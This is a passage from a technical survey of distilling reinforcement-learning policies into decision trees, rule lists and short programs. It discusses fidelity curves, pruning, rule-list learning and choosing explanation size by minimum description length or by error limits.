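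The depth limit alone is a poor guide to a tree's size. A full tree of depth 15 would have 32,767 questions, 18 times as many as these trees have. Reading 1,800 questions at ten seconds each would still take five hours. Farooq and Iqbal intend the whole trees for verification software, though a proof about a tree may not cover the network. They suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

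The choice of inputs affected fidelity more than depth did. With only the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes, a tree of depth 15 had 78.2% fidelity. Adding spatial inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 89.4%. Information about messages raised it to 94.7%, and information about task progress raised it to 97.9%. A fidelity curve therefore depends on the tree's inputs as well as on the policy, and it makes sense to try more informative inputs before adding leaves.

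Farooq and Iqbal also found that 68% of the disagreements were in crowded states, with at least three other drones in communication range, and only 7% were in states within two squares of another drone. The 7% is a share of all disagreements, so the error rate in these close encounters could still be high. If close encounters made up 1% of all states, the tree would be wrong in about 15% of them (7% of 2.1%, divided by 1%).

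In a team, one drone's tree may work well alongside networks but badly alongside other trees. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, measured both cases at depths 2, 4 and 6. Their method grows the teammates' trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the other trees will do. At depth 6, replacing a single agent's network with a MAVIPER tree kept more than 75% of the team's performance in all three test environments. When every team member became a tree, MAVIPER beat independently fitted trees at all three depths in a task where agents must spread out over several targets. They measured only performance, because they wanted trees that could be deployed. A fidelity curve for one member of a team should also state what controlled the others.

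### Pruning one large tree

Instead of fitting a new tree at each size, one can fit a large tree and remove branches step by step. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, did this for ten tasks. They distilled ready-trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, a limit that even the cart-pole tree grew far beyond its needs to fill. Then they compared three ways of pruning:

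- **Depth pruning** cuts every branch at a chosen depth and puts the commonest action there.
- **Impurity pruning** turns a question into a leaf when nearly all the training states that reach it have the same action.
- **Adaptive pruning** removes the parts of the tree that runs seldom use, and checks the return after each cut.

After every cut, they also merged neighbouring leaves that named the same action, which shortens the tree without changing any decision. The adaptive method works as follows:

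1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the shorter tree and measure its return.
4. Accept the cut if the return is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half.
5. Repeat until no further cut passes.

What counts as high enough depends on the previous tree. Let *R* be the original tree's return, Δ the loss allowed per step, and Φ an absolute floor. The next tree has to reach

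min(max(previous return − Δ, Φ), *R* − Δ).

With *R* = 200, Δ = 10 and Φ = 120, a tree must score at least 170 if the previous tree scored 180. If the previous tree scored 125, the floor applies and the next must score at least 120. After a lucky 230, the next tree must score only 190. Small losses can add up to 80 points, from 200 down to 120, even though each step from a score of 200 or less can lose at most 10.

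On most tasks, all three methods produced the same general shape. The return declined slowly as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply below a certain size. Adaptive pruning did best on most tasks, and on cart-pole it went from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. The lunar lander with continuously adjustable engines was less tidy. These are some of the adaptive steps that Ringer and Tokic list, with standard deviations:

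| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

These returns may be too noisy to take literally. A tree with 29 leaves scores higher than one with 116, and removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowers the return by 38 points. The standard deviations are nearly as large as the returns, presumably because some landings succeed and others end in a crash. With 20 test episodes per tree, the standard error of the difference between 32 and 31 leaves would be about 41 points, which is larger than the difference. With 100 episodes it would be 18, which would make the drop barely detectable. Measuring the difference to within 10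 points would take nearly 1,300 episodes for each tree.

The dip in the middle is more believable because it rests on several trees. The five listed trees with 116 to 126 leaves average 56% of the network's return, while the five with 29 to 33 leaves average 71%. But the dip only describes the trees that this pruning run produced. A 32-leaf tree also satisfies a limit of 126 leaves, so a curve showing the best return within each limit can't fall as the limit rises. Drawing that curve from these data would mean using the 32-leaf tree's return for limits up to 126 leaves. That tree would first need retesting on new episodes, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

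The lunar lander results support the claim that a tree of around 30 leaves can keep roughly 70% of the network's return, but not the choice of 32 leaves over 31 or 33.

These results also don't support any claim about fidelity, because Ringer and Tokic measured only return. On the version of the lander with separate on-off engines, their unpruned tree earned 233 and the network 149, so the tree must have controlled the lander differently. Adaptive pruning could increase such differences. It removes rarely used branches first and protects only those that affect the return, so a branch describing the network's odd but harmless behavior in rare situations would be among the first removed. To produce an explanation, one could use the same procedure but accept a cut only if disagreement with the network stays below a limit, with a separate limit for critical states.

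### Seeds, intervals and fresh states

Random choices affect which states the runs visit and which tree is produced, so each point on the curve needs several repetitions with different random seeds. The network should stay the same across repetitions because it is what the tree explains. Vos and Verwer trained a new network for each repetition, which suits a comparison of training methods. On cart-pole, their 16-leaf VIPER trees averaged 367 with a standard error of 121 over three seeds, while the networks they copied averaged 306 with a standard error of 112. Much of the spread in the trees' scores probably came from differences between the networks.

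**Confidence intervals.** Milani and colleagues set a good example by using ten seeds, running 100 episodes for each policy and reporting 95% intervals. The interval for fidelity should come from resampling whole episodes, since successive states in an episode are nearly identical and 10,000 of them contain much less information than 10,000 independent states. Perfect scores need intervals too. The depth-7 tree of Al-Tamari and Kadour balanced its pole in all 50 episodes, which is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Starting both trees from the same conditions helps when comparing two sizes, because a run of difficult starts then affects both equally.

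DAgger and VIPER both return the version that did best in validation, so its validation score will tend to be too high. The final score has to come from episodes that weren't used to fit or choose a version. The split should also keep each episode whole, because otherwise a test state may be only a fraction of a second away from a training state.

Fidelity and return belong on one plot, against the same measure of size, with the network's own return marked as a line. The 100-leaf power-grid tree earned 23.3% more reward than its network, so a plot of return alone would make it look better than a perfect copy. But in the heavily loaded states used for testing, it disagreed with the network's most likely action more than one time in five. Its action was among the network's top three 99.9% of the time, so some of the mismatches may have been near-ties. Dmitruka and Freivalds also found that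 the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected, so the tree would mislead an operator about what the network responds to.

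## Measuring the curve for rule lists and short programs

A curve measured with trees shows how well trees of each size copy a policy. Some policies that need a large tree fit into a few if-then rules or a few lines of code, and others are shorter as trees.

### The same policy as a list and as a tree

Rule lists are ordered, so the first line that fits the state determines the action, and a default covers the rest. For example, a warehouse vehicle might follow this list:

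1. If the aisle is narrow and a person is near, slow down.
2. If the floor is wet and the load is heavy, slow down.
3. Otherwise, keep going.

The list has two rules with four conditions in all, plus the default. The smallest tree for the same policy has six questions and seven leaves:

- Is the aisle narrow?
  - Yes: is a person near?
    - Yes: slow down.
    - No: is the floor wet?
      - Yes: is the load heavy? If so, slow down. If not, keep going.
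      - No: keep going.
  - No: is the floor wet?
    - Yes: is the load heavy? If so, slow down. If not, keep going.
    - No: keep going.

The questions about the floor and the load appear twice because two branches lead to them. With ten such pairs of conditions, the list would have 20 conditions and the smallest tree would have 2,046 questions.

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) argues that lists can be more compact than trees because they can express more at a given size. But "size" there means the depth of the tree or the number of conditions in the longest rule, and the total length can favour either form. Take the balanced tree from earlier, with 15 questions and 16 leaves. Writing it as a list, one leaf at a time, takes 15 rules with 32 conditions. (Separate rules would need 64, but in a list the earlier lines have already ruled out half of the answers.)

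*Fairwashing* (2019), which studies how rule lists can hide unfair decisions, describes a rule list as a comb-shaped tree, like the earlier lopsided tree.

In an unordered rule set, each rule applies independently of the others, so two rules may apply to the same case, or none may. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) choose the rule that agrees with the model more often when two apply, and the most common answer when none does. They explained a network that diagnosed depression, and their rules covered 95% to 98% of cases with little overlap.

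They also asked 33 people five questions each about the network. People given the researchers' own rule set, which grouped rules under headings such as an age range, answered 94.5% correctly and took 160 seconds per question. People given an ordinary rule set scored 89.2% and took 231 seconds, and those given an ordered list scored 83.7% and took 369 seconds. The three explanations came from different fitting methods, so differences in their content may account for some of the gap.

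### Fitting a list, and the price of a rule

Greedy methods build a list one rule at a time. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, adapt one called CN2, which works as follows:

1. Search for a rule that covers many states and usually names the policy's action there.
2. Add it to the end of the list and set aside the states it covers.
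3. Repeat until too few states remain or no useful rule turns up.

CN2 commonly scores a rule by multiplying the share of states it covers by how much its accuracy exceeds the overall frequency of the action it predicts. Suppose the policy brakes in 300 of 1,000 states, and two rules predict braking. One covers 100 states and is always right, so it scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. The other covers 300 states and is right in 240, so it scores 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15, and CN2 puts it first in the list. Later rules can't correct its 60 errors, because they apply only to states it doesn't cover.

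Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, which finds the best possible list instead. It minimises

share of cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. To distil a policy, one would use the policy's own actions as the right answers. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 recorded states, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 100 errors. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in the best list must cover at least a fraction λ of the cases, which is 100 states here. They also prove that, with two possible actions, the best list has at most 1/(2λ) rules, or 50, because a list with no rules is wrong at most half of the time.

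The limit on coverage matters for safety. If only 60 of the 10,000 states have a person in the vehicle's path, the best list at this λ cannot contain a rule that covers only those states, even if the list is wrong in all 60. Including such a rule requires a lower λ or a heavier weight on those states.

CORELS chooses from a set of candidate rules prepared in advance. With 122 candidates, there are about 25 billion ways to order five of them, so checking every list is impractical. CORELS uses the fact that later rules can't undo the errors of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.10, and three opening rules already misclassify 6% of cases. At λ = 0.01, those rules have a total of 0.09 (0.06 for errors plus 0.03 for length). Any longer list that starts with them has a total of at least 0.10, so CORELS discards all such lists. It usually found the best list within seconds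 and proved it optimal within about 10 minutes.

One task was to predict whether police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. The best list had two rules at λ = 0.01 and four at λ = 0.005. Angelino and colleagues also found that the best list varied more between samples of the data when λ was lower.

A fixed penalty per rule, like a fixed penalty per leaf, misses any lists that lie in a dent in the curve. Measuring the whole curve therefore requires limiting the number of rules instead. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) limits both the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, and uses samples to find lists close to the best.

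### Fidelity at different list lengths

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, convert small neural networks into rules that match them exactly. Their networks had hidden layers of six and three neurons and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone earns over $50,000. For a shorter version, they kept only the rules that applied to at least one training case:

| Dataset | Rules in exact version | Rules in shorter version | Fidelity of shorter version | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
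|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Removing 96% of the rules for adult income lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point, while removing 10% of the rules for cars lowered it by 5.5 points. The length of an exact explanation is therefore a poor predictor of how much of it one can cut.

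The last column matters most to someone looking for faults. The nursery network is wrong in only 1.2% of cases, so these errors hardly affect overall fidelity, but the shorter version matches the network on only about half of them.

The exact versions are also longer than they need to be. Lal and Mithal's method considers the inputs in a fixed order, which can split one broad rule into many narrow ones.

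Other studies of classifiers give less complete curves. Lakkaraju and Caruana reached about 85% agreement with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods they tested needed at least 20. *RuleMatrix* (2018) generates extra cases for the network to label, which raises the fidelity and length of the rule list. It recommends adding cases until the fidelity is good or the list passes a limit such as 60 rules.

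Bastani and colleagues found that 31-node trees copied a cart-pole policy much more faithfully than rule lists or rule sets did. The rule learners needed ranges instead of exact numbers, which turned four inputs into 28. The researchers suspect that this caused the gap by making overfitting more likely.

### Little evidence on sequential policies

Most of these figures come from classifiers, which make one decision per case. There is little evidence on policies that act step by step. Of the 34 surrogate methods Saulières lists, only two use rules. One attaches a linear formula to each region of states, and the other compares the state with stored examples, so neither produces a plain list of conditions.

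Coppens and colleagues produce such lists but don't report their fidelity for any list length. They count an action as acceptable if its probability is at least 90% of the most likely action's. If a policy goes up with probability 50%, right with 46% and left with 4%, a rule may name either up or right. This shortens the list, but a reader may expect "right" from a system that goes up more often.

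In their first test, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid to the top right corner while avoiding mud in the middle. Two rules captured the general route, which was to go right to the edge and then up, but they led through the mud. Coppens and colleagues then looked for states where the rules and the policy disagreed, and split the rules there. The resulting seven-line list restored the best possible performance.

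The second test used a Mario game. The first list had ten lines, seven of which named "jump". The ninth line was redundant because it named the same action as the default below it. An agent following this list did not finish the level. The refined rules scored about as well as the original policy, but one of the new rules has seven conditions, and the paper does not give the total length of the refined version.

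### Formulas, programs and combined tests

A linear policy gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and takes the action with the highest score. For the underpowered car on a hill, with two inputs and three actions, the policy has nine numbers. For the Atari game Seaquest, with 180 inputs and 18 actions, it has 3,258.

**Programs** can also use past observations. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. A person first supplies a sketch, a grammar of the permitted programs. The search then looks within that grammar for a program whose actions are close to a trained network's. It compares the two on a set of situations, and adds new ones that the program reaches when it drives. Without a sketch, 12 hours of searching found no program that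 could finish a lap.

One resulting program controls acceleration with two of the 29 sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 (on the simulator's scale) when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration depends on the current gap between the engine speed and its target, the sum of the last five gaps, and the latest change in engine speed.

| Lap time | Easier track | Harder track |
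|---|---|---|
| Network | 54.27 s | 1 min 49.66 s |
| Program without if-statements | 1 min 1.60 s | 2 min 45.13 s |
| Program with if-statements | 1 min 1.56 s | 2 min 38.87 s |

If-statements saved only 0.04 seconds on the easier track but more than six on the harder one. But the program is a poor description of the network. It took 45% longer than the network on the harder track and steered more smoothly. It also finished all four tracks that neither had trained on, while the network crashed on every one. Someone who studied the program to decide whether to approve the network would wrongly expect the network to handle new tracks.

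**Oblique trees** combine several inputs in one question. Suppose a policy for a game like Pong moves the paddle up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle. An oblique tree can copy this policy with one question, which is whether the ball's height minus the paddle's height is above zero. An ordinary tree can only compare each height with fixed numbers. If each height has 32 levels, an ordinary tree needs 62 questions and 63 leaves to copy the policy exactly.

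*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that fits decision trees that can also test the difference between two inputs, then converts them to Python programs. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks' scores on six of eight Atari games, while ordinary trees scored far lower. The programs failed on Tennis and on two simulated walking and hopping robots.

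The number of differences grows quickly, from 1,431 for 54 inputs to 14,706 for 172. INTERPRETER therefore removes inputs that never change, which cut Seaquest from 172 inputs to 54.

These experiments also weaken the case for VIPER's weighting of states. On the standard Atari version of Pong, VIPER performed about as well as DAgger for a given number of nodes, although its trees had been roughly a tenth the size of DAgger's on its inventors' own version of the game. The difference may come from the oblique questions or from limiting leaves instead of depth.

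### Comparing 40,000 distilled policies

The largest comparison of families is the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies: 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies belonged to 15 classes:

- linear policies
- ordinary trees of five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees of the same five sizes
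- small neural networks of four sizes, from two layers of 2 neurons to two layers of 16

For each task, they kept the policy with the highest return in each class and ran it for 100 new episodes. They compared these returns with the running times and program sizes described earlier. No class gave the best trade-off on every task. A small network did best on lunar lander, and a tree did best on Pong. None of the 15 classes solved Seaquest.

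Simpler policies were not always worse. On lunar lander, simplifying the policy reduced the return only past a certain point, and on Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

The study did not include rule lists, and its Atari results come from only about 100 policies per game. It also measured return, not fidelity, so it can't show which class best explains a given network. But it gives a good reason to try several classes.

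### Putting the families on one scale

Comparisons between families are meaningless if each is counted in its own units. A rule may have one condition or seven, so a penalty of 0.01 per rule differs from a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts trainable parameters for every kind of controller, which is more uniform, but a weight in a formula takes more work to use than a threshold in a tree.

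One solution is to use a single code for all families. The earlier code for cart-pole trees extends to lists. One bit marks each line as a rule or the default, and each action takes one bit. A condition takes nine bits: two for the input, five for the threshold, one for the direction of the comparison and one to show whether another condition follows. For a yes-no fact, one bit for the required answer replaces the threshold and direction.

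| Policy | As a tree | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicle | 32 bits | 22 bits |
| Balanced tree with 16 leaves | 152 bits | 320 bits |

With four families, two more bits identify which one follows.

The other solution is to repeat the timed reading test suggested earlier, with the same questions for each form. This measures effort that counting bits does not, such as subtracting two numbers or remembering earlier lines.

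Every family should also get the same inputs. INTERPRETER's trees are ordinary trees with differences added to their inputs, and a rule list could use those differences too. Part of one family's apparent advantage may therefore come from better inputs.

Once all the curves use one scale, the useful curve is their lower envelope, meaning the lowest error that any family reaches within each length limit. Suppose an engineer measures these rates of disagreement with one policy:

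| Length limit | Rule list | Ordinary tree | Oblique tree | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 12% | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| 200 bits | 9% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| 400 bits | 8% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

If the engineer had tried only ordinary trees, a 6% error limit would have seemed to require more than 200 bits, but the oblique tree meets it with 200. The engineer should retest the best explanation at each length on fresh episodes and check that readers can use its form, since a list that is 10 bits shorter is no improvement for an operator who has only worked with tree diagrams.

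## Choosing the size by minimum description length

The lower envelope gives the best explanation found at each length. Minimum description length (MDL), a principle Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is one rule for choosing among them. It measures both the explanation and its errors in bits and picks the explanation with the smallest total.

### A message in two parts

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present the principle as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the same list of inputs, but only Alice knows the label of each. For a policy, the inputs are *n* recorded states and the labels are the policy's actions. Alice sends the actions in two parts:

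1. A surrogate, which takes *L*(model) bits.
2. Corrections for the states where the surrogate is wrong, which take *L*(data given model) bits.

Bob runs the surrogate on every state and applies the corrections, which recovers all *n* actions exactly. A more detailed surrogate takes longer to describe but needs fewer corrections. MDL picks the surrogate that gives the shortest total message.

With two actions, a correction only has to identify the wrong state. If the surrogate is wrong in a share *d* of the *n* states, the corrections take about *n* × *h*(*d*) bits, where *h* is the binary entropy from the coin-flip example. For 50 errors in 1,000 states, that is 286 bits, close to the 291 needed to state the number of errors and then identify which 50 states are wrong. With more actions, each correction must also specify the right action, which adds 1.6 bits per error for a lunar lander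 with four actions and 7.8 for a power-grid controller with 219.

Yang and colleagues note that two-part codes are usually not the shortest available. In a prequential code, Alice sends the labels without a model, and Bob retrains his own model as they arrive. A label takes few bits to send if Bob's model already predicts it. This avoids having to design a code for models, but it doesn't measure how many bits it takes to describe any particular tree. Someone choosing a tree for people to read needs that measurement, so the two-part code suits explanations better.

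### The price of a tree

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, worked out a two-part code for decision trees. Their example has 14 Saturday mornings, each described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and each either suitable or unsuitable for some activity. A tree with three questions and five leaves gets all 14 right. Its cost is:

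- 8 bits for the structure, one for each node, to mark it as a question or a leaf
- 5.17 bits for the tests, since the first question picks one of four attributes and the other two each pick one of the three that remain
- 5 bits for the answers at the leaves
- 5.58 bits to state that no leaf has any exceptions

The perfect tree takes 23.75 bits in total. A single leaf that always predicts "suitable" takes about 16 bits, including its five corrections, so MDL selects the leaf. Quinlan and Rivest accept this result because 14 cases are too few to justify any question.

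They then compared their method with C4, one of the best tree-building methods of the time, on six datasets:

| Dataset | MDL: leaves | MDL: error on new cases | C4: leaves | C4: error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo | 11 | 0.6% | 11.0 | 0.55% |
| Discordant | 15 | 1.9% | 13.6 | 1.25% |
| LED | 83 | 26.9% | 56.0 | 28.1% |
| Credit | 14 | 17.4% | 32.5 | 16.1% |
| Endgame | 15 | 17.9% | 62.6 | 13.6% |
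| Prob-Disj | 17 | 20.5% | 42.6 | 14.9% |

MDL gave much smaller trees on the last three datasets, but those trees made more errors. Quinlan and Rivest think the last two trees were probably too small, and suspect that their code was inefficient. An inefficient code for trees uses more bits than necessary for each leaf, which makes MDL favor trees that are too small.

The earlier code for cart-pole trees is of the same kind and comes to roughly 10 bits per leaf.

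### Choosing among the four trees

At 10 bits per leaf, the engineer's four trees, which disagree with the policy in 12%, 5%, 2% and 1% of ordinary states, have these total lengths in bits:

| Leaves | Tree alone | With corrections for 1,000 states | For 10,000 states | For 100,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 569 | 5,334 | 52,976 |
| 16 | 160 | **446** | 3,024 | 28,800 |
| 64 | 640 | 781 | **2,054** | 14,784 |
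| 256 | 2,560 | 2,641 | 3,368 | **10,639** |

The trees and their error rates are the same in every column, but the best size rises from 16 leaves to 64 and then to 256 because Alice sends the tree only once, while the length of her corrections grows in proportion to *n*. The 4-leaf tree is best up to about 490 states, the 16-leaf tree up to 3,300 and the 64-leaf tree up to 31,700.

In most uses of MDL, *n* is the number of patients or houses in a dataset, which is hard to increase, but we can query a policy as many times as we like. If *n* is the number of queries, running more of them will always justify a longer explanation, until some tree matches the policy exactly. Two leaves are enough to match a policy with one threshold. But a network's border between "left" and "right" usually curves, and a tree that splits on one input at a time can only approximate a curve with steps, so adding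 smaller steps can always improve the match.

Using more bits for precise thresholds only slows this down. Quinlan and Rivest use log₂ *n* bits to encode a threshold chosen from *n* recorded values, which would raise the total to about 22 bits per leaf at 100,000 states. The 256-leaf tree would still have the shortest total description.

Quinlan and Rivest also tried counting every case several times, which imitates a larger dataset without adding information. When they counted each case twice, the Endgame tree grew from 15 leaves to 35 and its error fell from 17.9% to 11.5%, so the original tree had been too small. When they counted each case eight times, the tree grew to 71 leaves but its error was 12.0%, no better than when they counted each case twice. They had no theory for choosing how many times to count each case.

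This growth also occurs with methods other than MDL. *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997) tested five pruning methods on 19 datasets and found that trees often grew in proportion to the amount of training data, even when accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Where the sample size should come from

Since the number of queries is arbitrary, the *n* in the formula has to come from outside the fitting process. A natural choice is the number of decisions the reader will have to predict. The reader studies the tree once but encounters its errors repeatedly, much as Alice sends the tree once but sends corrections repeatedly. By this rule, an investigator reviewing 200 decisions would get the 4-leaf tree, a supervisor who has to anticipate 1,000 would get the 16-leaf tree, and a team monitoring 10,000 would get the 64-leaf tree.

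The engineer should still query the policy as often as practical when fitting the trees and measuring their errors. For example, the engineer might find from 100,000 queries that the 16-leaf tree is wrong in 5% of states, and then use that 5% in the formula with *n* = 1,000.

### The case for MDL

Measuring length and error in the same unit lets us compare explanations that differ in both. In the earlier comparison of families, a 200-bit oblique tree disagreed with the policy in 6% of states and a 400-bit ordinary tree in 3%. For 1,000 states, length and error total 527 bits for the oblique tree, 594 for the ordinary tree, and 629 for a 100-bit rule list with 12% disagreement, so the oblique tree is the best of the three.

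MDL also guards against fitting noise, because a single odd case isn't enough to justify a new leaf. At 5% disagreement, one more error adds about 4.25 bits of corrections, so a 10-bit leaf is worth adding only if it removes at least three errors. This is valuable when data are scarce, or when the recorded actions are random samples from the policy's probabilities. It matters less when the policy always gives the same answer in a given state and is easy to query, because testing on new states then reveals overfitting directly.

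MDL is also attractive because it has no settings to tune. Quinlan and Rivest quote Rissanen's prediction that MDL would determine the size of a decision tree "without the usually needed fudge factors". In *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, Proença and van Leeuwen (2019) argue that their method, Classy, has the same advantage. Classy builds a rule list by repeatedly adding the rule that saves the most bits per case it covers, and stops when no further rule would shorten the total description length.

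One of its lists sorts 101 animals into seven classes with four rules and a default. The first rule covers animals without a backbone, and the default is "mammal". The rules take 31.1 bits and the animals' classes another 110.4, for a total of 141.5. Without any rules, the classes would take about 255 bits in the same code. The list is right for 88 of the 101 animals, or 87%. (The paper calls this test accuracy, but the counts show that the same 101 animals produced the list.)

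On larger datasets, Proença and van Leeuwen measured accuracy on cases left out of the fitting. Here are four of their 17 comparisons, with C5.0, a descendant of C4, as the rival:

| Dataset | Classy: rules | Classy: accuracy | C5.0: leaves | C5.0: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 98% | 42 | 94% |
| Waveform | 25 | 75% | 81 | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | 78 | 92% | 266 | 96% |
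| Chess, 18 classes | 195 | 50% | 2,874 | 78% |

The lists are much shorter and usually only slightly less accurate. The chess result shows that the method still depends somewhat on its settings. Classy considered only rules with at most four conditions and ignored patterns that were too rare. When Proença and van Leeuwen allowed rarer patterns, it found longer chess lists that compressed the data better and ranked the classes more accurately.

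They also report a correlation of −0.92 between a list's relative compressed length and its ability to rank classes correctly on new cases, and regard this as support for MDL. But each point in that correlation is a different dataset, and easy datasets would be both more compressible and more predictable no matter how the list's size was chosen. The evidence would be stronger if, among lists of many lengths for the same dataset, the one with the shortest total description length also gave the best predictions.

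### The code's view of simplicity

With the code and *n* fixed, MDL has no free parameter, but the choice of code matters a great deal. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. For this reason, *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a policy's description length only relative to a fixed family of codes.

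Suppose the engineer's trees predict 4,000 decisions. With 32 levels per input, the 64-leaf tree has the lowest total, at 1,206 bits against 1,306 for the 16-leaf tree. With 1,024 levels per input, each leaf takes about 15 bits instead of 10, and the 16-leaf tree has the lowest total by 140 bits. The trees and their errors are the same in both cases, and a reader would hardly notice the extra digits in the thresholds.

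A code also works like a prior belief. Zhu and Srebro (2025) explain in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* that giving a model a description of *b* bits amounts to giving it a prior probability of 2^(−*b*). At 10 bits per leaf, each extra leaf makes a tree 1,024 times less probable before anyone has looked at the policy, and few engineers would defend that number as their own opinion.

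More data does not always correct a poor choice of code. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a problem with one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. With so many candidates, some bad classifier fits the whole sample by luck, and describing it takes fewer bits than correcting the good one's errors. If the good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, MDL can keep picking classifiers that are wrong nearly 36% of the time, however large the sample. Zhu and Srebro prove that the worst case is about 39%. This failure requires an unlimited supply of candidates, so it doesn't affect a choice among four trees scored on fresh states. It is a greater risk in a search through programs of any length.

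Zhu and Srebro's remedy is to multiply the model's bits by a weight λ that grows with the sample, for instance √*n*. The sum is then

λ × *L*(model) + *n* × *h*(*d*) = λ × [*L*(model) + (*n*/λ) × *h*(*d*)].

Only the ratio *n*/λ affects the choice. With λ = √*n*, a million queries lead to the same 16-leaf tree as 1,000 queries in ordinary MDL. The explanation still grows with the number of queries, but more slowly than in ordinary MDL. Zhu and Srebro's guarantee also holds for any λ that grows more slowly than *n*/log *n*, so it does not single out one value. Quinlan and Rivest's repeated counting instead raises the ratio, which favors larger trees.

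### Errors and effort that bits don't measure

Correcting an error takes the same number of bits whether the error is harmless or dangerous. If the explanation disagrees with the policy in 5% of 1,000 states, a leaf that removes two errors saves 8.5 bits but takes 10 to describe, so MDL excludes it. That is reasonable if the errors concern which way a warehouse vehicle turns round an empty shelf, but not if a person is in its path.

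Quinlan and Rivest suggest counting especially representative cases more than once, and an engineer could do the same with critical states. The 16-leaf tree is wrong on 8% of critical states and the 64-leaf tree on 1%, so if all the states were critical, the switch to 64 leaves would come at about 1,500 states instead of 3,300. But the engineer would then also have to choose how much weight to give critical states.

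Bits are also a poor measure of reading effort, as the balanced and lopsided 16-leaf trees showed. A more serious problem is that readers never receive the corrections, so they discover the errors when the system does something unexpected. MDL counts a bit of tree the same as a bit of corrections because both take up the same room in Alice's message, but equal length is no guide to how much study a reader should accept to avoid one surprise.

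### A sum or an error limit

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the two-part code but do not minimise the sum. They argue that explaining a neural network differs from learning from noisy data because the network is fully known, so the two parts can be kept separate. They look for the least complex explanation whose faithfulness stays above a limit the user sets. This is also what Rao's explanation complexity function describes.

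For the four trees, a limit of 5% disagreement selects the 16-leaf tree and a limit of 2% selects the 64-leaf tree, whether the engineer runs 10,000 queries or a million. More queries only make the measured error more precise. The engineer can also set a stricter limit for critical states. Allowing 5% in ordinary states and 2% in critical ones selects the 64-leaf tree.

An error limit can also select explanations that minimizing the sum never would. Suppose trees with 10, 20 and 30 leaves are wrong in 10%, 5% and 0% of states. Each step removes the same number of errors, but MDL never selects the 20-leaf tree, whatever the value of *n*. The entropy *h* falls fastest near zero, so the step from 5% to 0% saves more bits than the step from 10% to 5%. Any *n* large enough to justify 20 leaves over 10 therefore also justifies 30.

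The drawback of a limit is that it doesn't account for how much longer an explanation must be to meet it. If the engineer sets the limit at 4.9%, the 16-leaf tree misses it by a tenth of a percentage point, and the engineer has to choose a tree four times as long. Minimizing the sum would make the choice less sensitive to such a small difference. Anyone using a limit should therefore look at the next shorter explanation on the curve before accepting one that meets the limit.

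Both methods need someone to choose a number, either *n* or the error limit. The error limit is the better choice when somebody can state one, because "wrong at most once in twenty decisions" is easier for an overseer to understand and dispute than a sample size in a coding formula. Otherwise, MDL is more useful, provided that the engineer reports the code and *n* and checks whether other reasonable values would select a different tree.

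## Choosing the size with the information bottleneck

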